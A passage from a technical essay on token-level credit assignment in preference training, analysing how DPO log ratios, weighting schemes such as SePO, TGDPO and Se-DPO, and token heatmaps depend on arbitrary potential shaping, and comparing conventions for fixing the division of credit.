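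*Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes shaping from a model's predictions of how much text is still to come, notes that the usual guarantee assumes a fixed potential and does not apply directly if the potential is updated along with the policy. But the guarantee can be extended because, as Bahrpeyma explains, the terms still telescope if a state has the same potential when the learner arrives there as when it leaves. That condition fails if the software recomputes a stored response's arrival terms with a newer potential but keeps the old departure terms.

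### Weighted sums

If we give the tokens unequal weights $w_t$, the plus and minus copies of each potential have different weights and no longer cancel. Collecting the terms for each prefix gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -w_1 \Phi(x) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} (w_{t-1} - w_t)\, \Phi(s_t)$$

Each time the weight changes from one token to the next, the potential of the prefix between them remains in the result. Since that potential can be any number, it can reverse a ranking. Take a weight of 1.5 for the first token and 0.5 for the second:

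| Response | Total reward | Weighted, column (i) | Weighted, column (ii) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AE | 0.69 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| BG | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

AE has the higher weighted score in column (i) and BG has the higher one in column (ii), although both columns imply that labellers prefer BG 60% of the time. AE's score drops from 1.04 to 0.35 because the potential after A is −0.69 and the weight falls by 1 at that point. With β = 1 and a uniform reference model, the DPO log ratios give weighted scores of 0.08 for AE and −0.41 for BG, so in this example they rank AE first, as in column (i), even though labellers prefer BG.

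Discounting is a familiar case of unequal weights. Suppose a method multiplies each reward by 0.99 for every token that comes before it but does not discount the shaping terms. If AE earns its 0.69 on the first token and BG earns its 1.10 after 46 more tokens, BG's discounted reward is slightly smaller than AE's. If AE's reward is also delayed by 46 tokens, BG's is larger. Giving the shaping terms the same discount factor as the rewards avoids this.

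Averages fail less obviously, because they weight tokens equally within a response but differently between responses of different lengths. A response of four tokens with a total reward of 2 averages 0.5 per token, and one of ten tokens with a total of 3 averages 0.3. Subtracting 6 from both totals does not affect any comparison between the responses, but it changes the averages to −1.0 and −0.3, so the longer response now has the higher average.

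### Lowest steps, top tokens and clipping

The lowest step reward, which Yuan and colleagues used to rank mathematical solutions, also depends on how the credit is divided. In the four-response example, we can treat each token as a step and use the log ratios of two DPO models as step rewards. Both models have β = 1 and fit the labellers' preferences exactly. One has a uniform reference model. The other's reference model picks A or B with equal probability, but then writes E after A, and G after B, with probability 0.9.

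| Response | Lowest log ratio, uniform reference | Lowest log ratio, other reference |
|---|---|---|
| AG | 0.29 | −0.08 |
| AE | −0.69 | −0.18 |
| BG | −0.41 | 0.07 |
| BE | −0.69 | −1.03 |

The lowest-step rule picks AG with the uniform reference model and BG with the other one. Labellers prefer AG to BG two times out of three, and the sum of the log ratios ranks AG first with both reference models.

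The rule makes more sense when a step's reward is its correctness, as in some earlier work. One wrong step can ruin a solution, so it is reasonable to judge the solution by its worst step. But when a step's reward is a change in value, as it is for Yuan and colleagues, a sound step such as A in the last column can have the lowest reward.

*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* proposes SePO, which uses log ratios to choose training data. SePO first trains a small DPO model and scores every token with it. It then trains the final model only on the tokens with the highest log ratios in each preferred response and the lowest in each rejected response. Suppose SePO keeps one token of AG. With a uniform reference model, the log ratios are 0.29 for A and 0.41 for G, so SePO keeps G. If the reference model instead generates G after A with probability 0.9,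 the log ratios are 0.39 for A and 0.07 for G, so SePO keeps A.

The method's derivation starts with the correct equation, in which a token's reward is its log ratio plus a difference of soft values. Summing over the whole response cancels the soft values, which justifies using the log ratios for totals. But the method then ranks individual tokens, where the soft values don't cancel. Training on just 30% of the tokens still beat competing methods on three benchmarks, so the selection is useful for training even though the preferences don't determine it.

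Clipping token rewards can erase a preference. If we cap every token reward at 1, AG scores 1.69 and BG 1.00 in column (i), but both score 1.00 in column (ii). A token's share of the summed absolute rewards also depends on the potential. A accounts for 39% of that sum for AG in column (i) and none of it in column (ii). To motivate its method, the SePO paper reports that about 36% of the tokens in preferred responses held 80% of the reward in one dataset. That figure describes how GPT-4 divided the reward among tokens, and other divisions with the same totals could be much more or much less concentrated.

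The log ratios pass the test, since equivalent token rewards lead to the same ideal DPO model. The token with the lowest log ratio is therefore well defined for a given β and reference model. But the log ratios measure soft advantages, not how much the labellers liked each token.

### Weighting tokens by their own log ratios

We chose the weights in the examples above in advance, but some training methods calculate them from the log ratios, so dividing the credit differently would change the weights as well as the rewards. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first trains an ordinary DPO model and then uses its log ratios $\hat r$ to guide a second run. Each token has the weight $1 + \alpha \hat r$ in the preferred response and $1 - \alpha \hat r$ in the rejected one, where α is a positive constant small enough to keep the weights positive.

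Zhu and colleagues call a token in a preferred response dispreferred if its log ratio is negative. The method would therefore give less weight to "Around" in the museum example, although no labeller disliked the word. The weight of such a token is still positive, so the loss still favours raising its probability, only less strongly. Zhu and colleagues instead expect training to lower the probability.

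Se-DPO, the method of Zhao and colleagues, updates its token weights during training and needs no earlier DPO run. For about the first 4% of steps, every token has weight 1 because the log ratios are still close to zero. After that, a small network computes each weight from the size of the log ratio and the reference model's entropy. Se-DPO then scales the weights in each response to average 1 and uses the weighted sums in the DPO loss.

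Dividing by the mean prevents the network from reducing the loss by shrinking all the weights, but it doesn't make the weighted sums telescope. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 also average 1, and they reversed the ranking of AE and BG. If weights were proportional to the size of the token reward, A and G in the response AG would have weights of 0.77 and 1.23 under column (i), and 0 and 2 under column (ii).

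The theory behind both methods has a related gap. Each treats the weights as a separate β for every token, which leaves a normalizing term at every prefix. In ordinary DPO the only such term belongs to the prompt, and it cancels. With these methods, the two responses pass through different prefixes, so the terms generally remain. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and call their loss an approximation. Zhu and colleagues prove that dropping the terms doesn't change which models maximize the preference probability of a single pair. However, the loss sums over many pairs, and the dropped terms affect how strongly each pair influences the model, so removing them can move the optimum for the whole dataset.

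### What the defence of Se-DPO establishes

Zhao and colleagues concede that token rewards are not unique, but they defend the log ratio as a reproducible convention. They add that it works in their ablations, which are experiments that remove or freeze one part of the method at a time.

Reproducibility is an advantage because other researchers can check the numbers and build on them. But many other conventions are equally reproducible, including putting all of the reward on the last token, which would give completely different weights.

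The ablations show that weighting by the size of the log ratio alone, without the entropy, already improves on plain DPO. Freezing the weights at the end of the warm-up gives up most of the gain. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rates were:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% |
| Weights frozen after warm-up | 41.2% | 38.3% |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% |

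Se-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about a fifth longer than plain DPO's, but it still led after correction for length, 47.4% to 38.2%. The same model's MT-Bench score, however, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Se-DPO scored 28.8% on Arena-Hard with the default warm-up, but only 22.1% with no warm-up and 22.8% with a 20% warm-up, both slightly below plain DPO's 23.2%.

The ablations show that the weights help on some benchmarks, but not that they identify the tokens responsible for the labels, because every ablation uses either the log ratio or no token reward, and none tests an equivalent token reward in place of the log ratio. Larger weights on tokens whose probabilities have already moved away from the reference model's might also just speed up changes that training had begun.

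An experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to the missing comparison. They took token rewards from two DPO models, one trained with β = 0.1 and the other with β = 0.01. The two models differed considerably, with win rates of 34.8% and 41.7% on AlpacaEval 2. When Zhu and colleagues used their log ratios to guide TGDPO, the resulting models reached 42.8% and 43.9%, and both scored 34.3% on Arena-Hard. They present this as robustness to the quality of the token rewards, which is useful in a training method. But if quite different token rewards lead to almost equally good models, we can't use benchmark results to determine which rewards assigned credit correctly.

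A cleaner experiment would shape the log ratios with an arbitrary potential, calculate the weights from the shaped values and train again. If the gains remained, they would not depend on how the log ratio divides credit among tokens. If the gains disappeared, the log ratio would be a better training signal than the shaped values, but the labellers' choices would still fit both equally well.

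## How to read a token heatmap

Token scores can help training even if they divide the credit arbitrarily. Heatmaps need a stricter standard, because people use them to judge which words were good or bad.

### The salary summary

Later heatmaps of DPO log ratios build on a figure that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2024. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on the Reddit summaries. They chose a post by someone who had named a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 in a job interview and was offered $38,000. One summary correctly gives the offer as 38k and describes an entry-level position. In a second version, the researchers changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position. They coloured each token of both versions by its log ratio, with the model from before DPO as the reference.

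The paper interprets the heatmap as indicating that the model can assign credit, because the false words stand out while the other words keep comparable values. The management position stands out even though it comes after the false salary. The paper describes this as a promising sign of "stitching", a reinforcement learning term for combining pieces of separate examples into something no single example contained. Its appendix adds a false "busted knee" in a summary about running and a false "iPhone" in one about cameras. The evidence is qualitative, and the paper doesn't count missed errors or correct words that also stood out.

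According to the caption, darker tokens have higher values. A dark "250k" would therefore be a token that DPO had made more probable, and an error should be lighter than the words around it. A reader who expects errors to be highlighted in dark will read the colours the wrong way round. The model ranked the two summaries correctly, so the false version has the lower total, which is consistent with its errors being light. But the caption and the discussion give no numbers for single tokens.

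Some of the agreement between the two versions is automatic. Their first 14 tokens, out of about 35, are identical, up to "was offered". A token's log ratio depends only on the token and its prefix, so these 14 tokens must have the same values in both versions. Only the tokens after the false salary can show whether an error changes the credit of nearby tokens.

### What a colour measures

If the model has learned the right totals, a token's colour shows its soft advantage, which is how much the token changes the response's prospects if the reference model writes the rest. This can differ greatly from the quality of the word.

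Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from an AI company, describes a model that learns only that its final answer, 21, was wrong. It doesn't learn whether it got the order of operations wrong or made a slip in the arithmetic. Suppose the question was 5 + 2 × 3, and a response consists of one token for the operation to do first and one for the answer. The correct answer, 11, has a total reward of 1, and 21 has a total reward of 0. The reference model starts with either operation half the time. After "add" it writes 21 with probability 0.98, and after "multiply" it writes 11 with probability 0.98. With β = 1, the log ratios are:

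| Response | Operation | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| add, 21 | −0.59 | −0.03 | −0.62 |
| multiply, 21 | 0.37 | −0.99 | −0.62 |
| multiply, 11 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| add, 11 | −0.59 | 0.97 | 0.38 |

After "add", the wrong answer is almost colourless, because the reference model was nearly certain to write it. After "multiply", the same number has one of the lowest values possible in this tree. A reader who looks for the error by picking out the most strongly coloured number would miss it in the first response.

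The negative score on "Add" makes sense in this example because adding first is the mistake. But the scores depend only on the rewards and on how the reference model tends to continue. "Add" would get the same −0.59 if adding first were harmless and the reference model tended to make a mistake afterwards, as happened with "Around" in the museum example.

Where the blame falls also depends on β. With β = 0.1 and the same rewards, the values in the first row become −0.32 for "add" and −0.61 for "21". The reference model has a 2% chance of recovering after "add", and a small β gives that chance much more weight, so most of the blame moves from the operation to the answer.

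Within a false phrase, the colour is often at the beginning. For *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Jiang, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 correct rejected responses by changing only the undesirable parts. They then trained a model with DPO on the corrected and original versions and tracked the probabilities of the tokens that differed. The first token of a wrong passage typically had a low probability, and the later tokens had notably higher ones because they fit the tokens just before them.

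A token can't get much blame if the trained model gives it a high probability. The reference probability is at most 1, so the token's log ratio, scaled by β, can't be lower than β times the logarithm of the trained model's probability. For example, if β = 0.1 and the trained model gives the second token of a false phrase a probability of 0.9, that token's scaled log ratio can't be lower than about −0.01. If the later tokens are all this likely, the heatmap will show almost no blame after the first token, even if the whole phrase is false.

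### The ceiling on credit

Credit has a limit of its own, which comes from the reference model. The trained model's probability is at most 1, so

$$\lambda(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} \;\le\; \beta \log \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Blame has no similar limit, whatever the token's reference probability, because the trained model can give any token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. The table shows the highest possible log ratio for β = 0.1, next to the log ratio of a token whose probability DPO has cut to a tenth of its reference value.

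| Reference probability | Highest possible log ratio | Log ratio after a cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | −0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | −0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | −0.23 |

The ceiling makes sense for a soft advantage, because a token that the reference model generates 99% of the time accounts for most of the average it is compared with, so it can't be much better than that average.

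A token's colour makes much less sense as a measure of its importance. A good reference model, given the Reddit post, will probably copy the correct salary with high confidence. The correct "38" must then be nearly colourless, however much the labellers cared about it. Its importance can show up only indirectly, through strong blame for wrong salaries in other responses.

The ceiling on credit also varies along a response. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) reports that in UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 response pairs scored by GPT-4, the first tokens of a response have much lower log probabilities than later ones, which have more context to build on. If the reference model follows the same pattern, early tokens have a higher ceiling. A heatmap could then show the strongest credit near the start even if labellers cared equally about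 every part of the response.

### Why zero is not a neutral midpoint

The average log ratio over the reference model's next tokens is below zero whenever the two models differ, although the midpoint in most heatmaps' colour scales can make zero look like the value of an average token. The average is negative because the normalization condition fixes the average of $e^{\lambda/\beta}$ at 1 and the exponential curve bends upwards. It equals −β times a KL divergence.

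Suppose the next word can be "great", "good" or "awful", and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The trained model gives them 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. With β = 1, the log ratios are 0.59, 0 and −1.61, and their average is −0.34. "Good" has no colour, although it is 0.34 better than what the reference model would write on average.

The gap between zero and the average varies from prefix to prefix. It is very small where the two models nearly agree, and can be large where DPO has changed the model's predictions a lot. Two tokens of the same colour at different places in a response may therefore be at different distances from the typical alternative.

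The source of the text also matters, because log ratios average above zero on text generated by the trained model. If a developer compares heatmaps of the trained model's answers and the old model's answers, the trained model's will tend to look better as long as training changed the model, even if the training pairs had random labels.

A researcher can move the midpoint by subtracting the reference-weighted average log ratio at each prefix. The centred values are good for comparing a token with its alternatives. But they no longer add up to the response's log ratio, and because the total subtracted differs between responses, they can't replace it in a comparison of two responses.

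### What later studies found

Later heatmaps look less convincing than the one for the salary summary. Jiang and colleagues coloured one pair of responses that the model had not seen in training. The prompt lists five numbers and asks which comes first in descending order. With ordinary DPO, the colours were nearly uniform, though some wrong tokens, such as "13", had lower values. Their method gives extra weight to tokens that differ between a rejected response and its corrected version, especially where the model is unsure. It assigned more credit to the phrase "descending order" and more blame to wrong tokens.

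If Jiang and colleagues used the same β and reference model for both heatmaps, the ceiling does not explain why "descending order" is pale under ordinary DPO, even though the phrase repeats the prompt and should be easy to predict. They used the same formula for both, so the ceiling would also be the same, and their own method's higher values show that ordinary DPO had not reached it. The difference must then come from the training data and the weights.

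Across all held-out pairs, ordinary DPO ranked the two responses correctly 72.2% of the time with an average margin of 0.54, compared with 73.6% and 0.74 for the paper's method. If 50 tokens contribute equally to a margin of 0.54, each contributes about 0.01. A model with a nearly uniform heatmap can therefore still rank whole responses almost as well as the paper's method.

In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined a correct and an incorrect answer to a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The DPO log ratios were high on line breaks in both answers but low on "$7", "$133" and "$135". Their reward models started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct by default, and they trained the DPO model with β = 0.2 for one epoch. The mathematics data had 45,364 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

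The ceiling can explain why correct figures are pale, if a model of this size can predict the result of a simple calculation. "$135" is an error in this example, so the ceiling doesn't explain why it isn't blamed. An earlier slip may have made it almost certain, just as "21" was almost certain after "add". Both effects would occur in a perfectly trained DPO model.

The credit on line breaks must have another cause. A reference model often gives a line break a probability well below 1, which leaves room for credit but doesn't explain why the line break receives it. Chen and colleagues suggest that tokens with a high probability need not deserve a high reward. That is true, but a high probability alone doesn't produce a high log ratio, because a token with probability 0.99 under both models gets zero. They also suggest that the reference model causes outliers, which fits the ceiling better,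 since the log ratio can rise highest for the tokens that are least probable under the reference model.

Another possible explanation lies in their data. Nine models of different sizes wrote the answers, and the stronger ones presumably got more of them right. If the stronger models also laid out their solutions differently, line breaks would help predict which answer was correct. Training on pairs in which the same model wrote both answers would test this.

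Zhao and colleagues propose instead that the high log ratios on line breaks reflect an early stage of training, because token rankings in their own run settled only gradually. But a ranking can settle with line breaks still at the top. Evidence for their explanation would have to come from a run in which the log ratios on line breaks start high and then fall.

The contrast in Chen and colleagues' figure may be exaggerated because they standardized the rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes each token's colour depend on the other tokens. For example, if 18 of 20 tokens have a log ratio of 0, an important number has 0.1 and a line break has 1, the number's standardized value is 0.21, which is barely visible. Without the line break, it would be 4.24.

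A model whose heatmap looks better may still be worse at ranking whole answers. In this example, Chen and colleagues' reward model gives high scores to correct tokens and low scores to wrong ones, yet the DPO model ranked whole GSM8K answers more accurately. The reward model was still the better training signal. Reinforcement learning with it produced a model that solved 72.2% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 68.7% when the DPO log ratios were used instead.

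Liu and colleagues averaged over many responses instead of selecting one. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the mean difference in log probability between the DPO model and its reference model on held-out UltraFeedback data. Most tokens became less probable, and a few changed greatly. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end token fell the most, and it fell further with a smaller β. The models also wrote longer answers. With β = 0.01, which gave the best benchmark score, the average length rose from 205 to 359 tokens.

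The general fall is roughly what we would expect from the negative average at each prefix. The match is only rough because other models wrote the UltraFeedback responses. The change at the end token needs another explanation, because the normalization condition doesn't single that token out. Liu and colleagues infer that the models learned to prefer longer outputs. Ending a response rules out every longer continuation, so a preference for length appears as blame on the end token. Most readers never see that token, and a heatmap that leaves it out can hide one of the largest changes DPO made.

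A small average change across contexts doesn't show that DPO had little effect on a token, because gains in half of the contexts can cancel losses in the other half.

### Checks for a published heatmap

A heatmap needs a caption that gives β, the reference model and the model that wrote the text. The caption should also give the log ratios of a few tokens as numbers, so that readers don't have to guess the sign. Liu and colleagues leave β out of their token differences, while Rafailov and colleagues multiply by it. A difference of −10 means that a token has become about 22,000 times less probable, but multiplying it by β = 0.01 gives −0.1, which would look slight on a colour scale made for β = 0.1.

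Next, a researcher can add the salaries that either model might write after "was offered", with their log ratios and reference probabilities. Suppose β is 0.1 and DPO raises "38" from 0.95 to 0.97 while "250" falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. Then "38" has a log ratio of 0.002 and "250" has −0.23. The correct salary looks irrelevant on its own, but the gap between the two log ratios shows how much DPO shifted the model toward "38" over "250". This gap doesn't depend on where zero lies, but it does depend on how the reference model would continue after each salary, unless the response ends there.

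We have to compare complete responses to remove that dependence on how credit is divided. A researcher can change one word in a response, add up the log ratios for each version separately, including the end token, and take the difference between the two totals. Potential shaping can't change this difference, and labellers can check the preference it predicts.

The edits need a control. An offer of 250k is false, but the reference model also gives it a very low probability, and improbable tokens have the most room for large log ratios. Writing "38 thousand" instead of "38k" might be nearly as improbable without being false. If harmless rewordings stand out as much as errors do, the heatmap is marking improbable tokens rather than errors.

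An experiment in *SAEPO* (2026), a paper on a different kind of token score, would suit DPO heatmaps well. A large model made a minimal change to one step of a math solution to introduce or correct an error, and a separate blind pass checked that the edit had worked. This gave 304 new errors and 120 corrections. The researchers estimated how often a small model would reach the right answer from each version. New errors lowered the average success rate from 0.74 to 0.17, and corrections raised it from 0.15 to 0.32.

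The scores proposed in *SAEPO* also moved in the expected direction on average. For DPO, one could run the same test with log ratios and have the reference model generate the continuations. A step's correctness and its effect on the chance of success need separate checks, because only 62% of the corrections raised the estimated success rate and 23% lowered it. Sampling noise may account for some of the drops, but a correct step can also lead a weak model into a calculation it can't finish, which would make the step's soft advantage negative.

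Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, also used edited text, but with Llama 3.1 8B, which they had not trained with DPO. They took two nearly identical texts, one about having spaghetti and the other about having pancakes. For each token, they computed the log ratio of its probability under a prompt about a user, such as "User time profile: morning", to its probability under a prompt with an empty profile. They then took the absolute change in this log ratio between the texts at each position and converted the changes into z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the text's mean.

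The altered words had z-scores between 1.78 and 4.26, or between 1.01 and 3.69 with another model, Gemma 2 9B. Blair and Larson conclude that a prompt alone can produce localized credit assignment. Comparing two versions of a text is a better design than colouring one, but their measure makes a positive result easy to get. Every token before the edit has the same prefix in both texts, so its change is exactly zero. At the edit, the measure compares two different words, which will almost always have different log ratios.

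The z-scores don't show how large the difference is. If only one of $n$ tokens changes, its z-score is $\sqrt{n-1}$, whether its log ratio changed by 5 or by 0.0001. The spaghetti text has about 24 tokens, so the maximum is about 4.8, not far above the reported 4.26. The reported score shows that the change was concentrated on one word, but not that it was big enough to matter. If two tokens change equally, neither can score above $\sqrt{(n-2)/2}$, so a text with two edits tends to have lower scores simply because of how z-scores are calculated.

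Taking absolute values also removes the sign, so a model that rates spaghetti as more suitable for the morning than pancakes could get the same score as one that rates it less suitable. The z-scores hide the overall level of change too, since adding the same amount to the change at every position would leave them unchanged. Printing the signed log ratios next to the z-scores would solve both problems. Swapping spaghetti for lasagne would provide the missing control, because neither fits a morning profile and the change should be small.

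A single trained model is not enough for any of these checks, because Zhao and colleagues found that the top-ranked tokens change considerably during a run. Comparing several random seeds and late checkpoints would show which colours are stable. Strong colours may be somewhat safer, because Zhao and colleagues also found that the link between the reference model's uncertainty and unstable log ratios was weaker for tokens with large log ratios than for those with small ones.

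Stable colours can still depend on how DPO divides the credit. A researcher can check this by redrawing the heatmap under a different anchor, which is an explicit rule for picking one member from a class of equivalent token rewards. One anchor might concentrate the credit on a few tokens while another spreads it smoothly, but each response's total stays the same. If "250k" is the worst token in one heatmap and unremarkable in the other, both heatmaps still fit the labellers' choices between whole summaries equally well.

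## Conventions that fix the division of credit

We can't determine from labellers' choices which anchor is right. But each anchor corresponds to a particular question about a token, and we can judge whether a reader has that question in mind. Anyone who publishes token credits should therefore name the anchor.

The table shows five anchors in the four-response example. The last two rows use a uniform reference model, and the DPO row uses β = 1.

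| Anchor | Question | A | G after A | E after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | What was the finished response worth? | 0 | 1.79 | 0.69 |
| Least squares | Which division has no large credits? | 0.83 | 0.96 | −0.14 |
| Least absolute values | Which division has the most zeros? | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Mean value | How did the token change the average outcome? | 0.35 | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| DPO log ratio | How did the token change the soft prefix value? | 0.29 | 0.41 | −0.69 |

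The first three rows keep the total rewards we started with, such as 1.79 for AG and 0 for BE. All four totals are 0.90 lower in the mean value row and 1.10 lower in the DPO row. We can't detect either shift by comparing responses, because it changes every total by the same amount.

### One lump or equal shares

Putting the whole reward on the last token requires no β, no reference model and no guess about how a response might have continued, but the resulting credits contain no information about the other tokens. In *RED*'s example, a model is asked whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse and answers "Yes", followed by a full sentence. The reward model scores the answer 0.8, and the end marker receives all of it, although "Yes" already answered the question.

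Learning from a single reward at the end is also hard. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small model to write positive film reviews of various fixed lengths. When the whole reward was on the last token, training became less stable as the reviews got longer, and some runs collapsed. Every method that gave each token some reward stayed stable, including one that divided the total equally among the tokens.

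Equal spread gives each token of AG a credit of 0.90 and each token of AE a credit of 0.35. The token A therefore has two credits at the same prefix, depending on what follows it, so nobody can compute its credit until the response is finished. A token reward must be a single number for each prefix and token, so equal spread is not in the class of equivalent token rewards.

Least squares is a close relative that does belong to the class. We keep the four totals fixed and look for the token rewards with the smallest sum of squares over the tree, counting each token at each prefix once. If A gets $a$, then G and E after it must get 1.79 − $a$ and 0.69 − $a$, so we minimize

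$$a^2 + (1.79 - a)^2 + (0.69 - a)^2$$

The minimum is at $a$ = (1.79 + 0.69)/3 = 0.83, which leaves 0.96 for G and −0.14 for E.

The least-squares credit depends on continuations that nobody would write, so it is less neutral than it looks. Suppose a nonsense token H can also follow A, and AH has a total reward of −5. The least-squares credit for A then falls from 0.83 to −0.63, even if no model ever writes H. We could weight each token by its probability under the reference model, but then the credit would depend on that model, as it does for DPO.

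Credit also depends on the level of the totals, which comparisons don't determine. If we subtract 0.90 from all four totals, A's credit falls from 0.83 to 0.23. The size of A's credit, and in other examples its sign, therefore depends on an arbitrary constant. Only the gap between A and B, 0.46, stays the same.

### Sparse and smooth potentials

Minimising the sum of absolute credits does not determine a unique division within a single response. The reason for trying it is that a heatmap with a few coloured words is easier to read than one with faint colours everywhere. But AG has a total credit of 1.79, and any non-negative credits that add up to this total have the same sum of absolute values. Credits of 0 and 1.79, 0.69 and 1.10, and 1.79 and 0 therefore all tie.

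Over the whole tree, the other responses can break the tie. If we count each token at each prefix once, the total absolute credit is smallest when A's credit is 0.69, the median of 0, 0.69 and 1.79. This gives column (i) of the original table. If we instead add up the absolute credits response by response, A counts twice, and every credit for A between 0 and 0.69 gives the same minimum total. Columns (i) and (ii) are then equally sparse.

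*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) turns this idea into a general procedure. The procedure adds potential shaping to any reward function that can be evaluated, including a neural network, and uses gradient descent to find the potential that minimizes a chosen cost. A sparsity cost averages $|r|$ or $\log(1 + |r|)$ over transitions. A smoothness cost applies the same formulas to the difference between two consecutive rewards, so that a reader can follow a trend. Jenner and Gleave recommend trying several costs and showing the user all the results, because each cost captures only one way for a reward to be simple.

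They first tested it on a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 on a goal square and 0 elsewhere. They obscured this reward by shaping it with the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random potentials. In each case the procedure recovered something close to the original. It also recovered a less sparse reward for following a diagonal path to the goal.

Processing worked less well on rewards learned from data. The researchers trained reward models on artificial demonstrations and on artificial preference comparisons in the same grids. After processing, the models trained on comparisons still looked very noisy, though the goal square tended to stand out a little more. The models trained on demonstrations differed even more from the true reward.

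In mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the learned rewards became considerably simpler but stayed somewhat noisy. When Jenner and Gleave shaped the true reward by hand and processed it, the curves were clean, so they conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects errors in the learned rewards. Searching over potentials can therefore also help find errors, because an irregularity that no potential can remove must also affect the totals, and further comparisons could expose it.

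Text is a less favourable setting than a grid. In a grid, many routes cross the same square, so one potential has to fit all of them. In text, only one path leads to each prefix, and sampled responses usually diverge early. After that, each response shares no further prefixes with the others in the data, and the absolute-value penalty ties as it did for AG. The logarithmic penalty is lowest when one token gets all the credit, but it doesn't determine which token. For AG it is 1.03 if either token gets everything and 1.28 if they share the credit equally.

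Divisions can also tie on smoothness. In our tree, if we measure smoothness by absolute differences, every credit for A between 0.35 and 0.90 is equally smooth. Jenner and Gleave also let the potential of the starting state vary, which changes the sparsest division. If we subtract the same number, between 0.69 and 1.10, from all four totals and give A and B zero credit, the sum of absolute credits falls from 2.89 to 2.20. The sparsest division then puts all the credit on the last token.

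To apply the procedure to a language model, a researcher would need several continuations of each prefix, so that its potential has to suit more than one ending. They would also have to specify how often to count each continuation and set the potential of finished responses to zero. A table could not hold all the potentials, so a network would have to compute them, and its own tendencies would determine the result wherever several solutions met the objective equally well. The grid experiment suggests that researchers could test the procedure by writing a program that deducts points for planted errors, shaping its reward at random, and checking whether the procedure puts the deductions back on the errors.

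### Changes in the average outcome

The mean value anchor has a more concrete interpretation. We choose a continuation policy, which is a fixed model that finishes incomplete responses. The value of a prefix is the average total reward of the responses this policy produces from that prefix, and a token's credit is the change in value when that token is added. With uniform continuations, the average is 0.90 at the prompt and 1.24 after A, so A gets 0.35. AE has a total reward of 0.69, so E after A gets −0.55. The DPO log ratio approaches these credits when β is very large.

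Among equivalent token rewards, this anchor selects the one whose average is zero at every unfinished prefix:

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = 0$$

Here $\mu$ is the continuation policy. Exactly one member of each class satisfies this condition, and we can find its potential by working back from the finished responses, as we did for DPO. The DPO condition instead requires the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model to be 1, which makes the average of $r$ itself negative wherever the two models differ.

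A zero average is useful for a heatmap because an uncoloured token is then as good as the average token sampled from $\mu$ at that position. Unlike centred DPO log ratios, these credits also preserve comparisons between responses, because they add up to the response's total reward minus the average at the prompt.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, also prove that the credits of different tokens are uncorrelated when an answer is either right or wrong and the model being trained writes the continuations. The expected squares of the credits along a response therefore add up to the variance of the final reward. The same argument works for our example, where the variance of the total reward under uniform choices is 0.42. The choice between A and B contributes 0.12 and the choice between G and E contributes 0.30. These contributions measure how much of the uncertainty about the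 outcome each choice resolves.

These credits depend on which model finishes the response. If $\mu$ is the ideal DPO model for β = 1, which writes A two thirds of the time and G three quarters of the time, the credit for A falls to 0.23 and the credit for E after A falls to −0.82. An anchor based on the model in training therefore moves as the model improves. A word that isn't wrong can also still get negative credit. In the museum example, "Around" gets −0.20 because the reference model often names the wrong hour after it.

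The other weakness is the amount of sampling required. Suppose a prefix leads to a correct answer half the time, and we estimate this from 100 sampled continuations. The standard error is 0.05, and for the difference between two such estimates it is about 0.07, which is larger than the effect we would expect most single tokens to have. Even at this precision, a response of 1,000 tokens would need 100,000 continuations.

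### Scores of unfinished text

*RED* avoids the sampling by using the reward model to score every prefix. The credit of a token is the score after it minus the score before it. These differences telescope, so the credits add up to the score of the finished response minus the score of the bare prompt. This is potential shaping of the last-token reward, where the potential is the score for every unfinished prefix and zero for the finished response.

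Both scores depend only on the prefix and the token, so these credits are ordinary token rewards in the sense used here, although the paper calls them non-Markovian on the grounds that they depend on the previous state or on the complete sequence.

Their values in the four-response example depend entirely on what the reward model outputs for unfinished text. If it assigns zero to the prompt, A and B, we get column (ii). If it assigns 0.69 to A instead, we get column (i). If it assigns every prefix the average score of its uniform continuations, we get the mean value anchor. All these reward models score finished responses identically and predict the same preferences.

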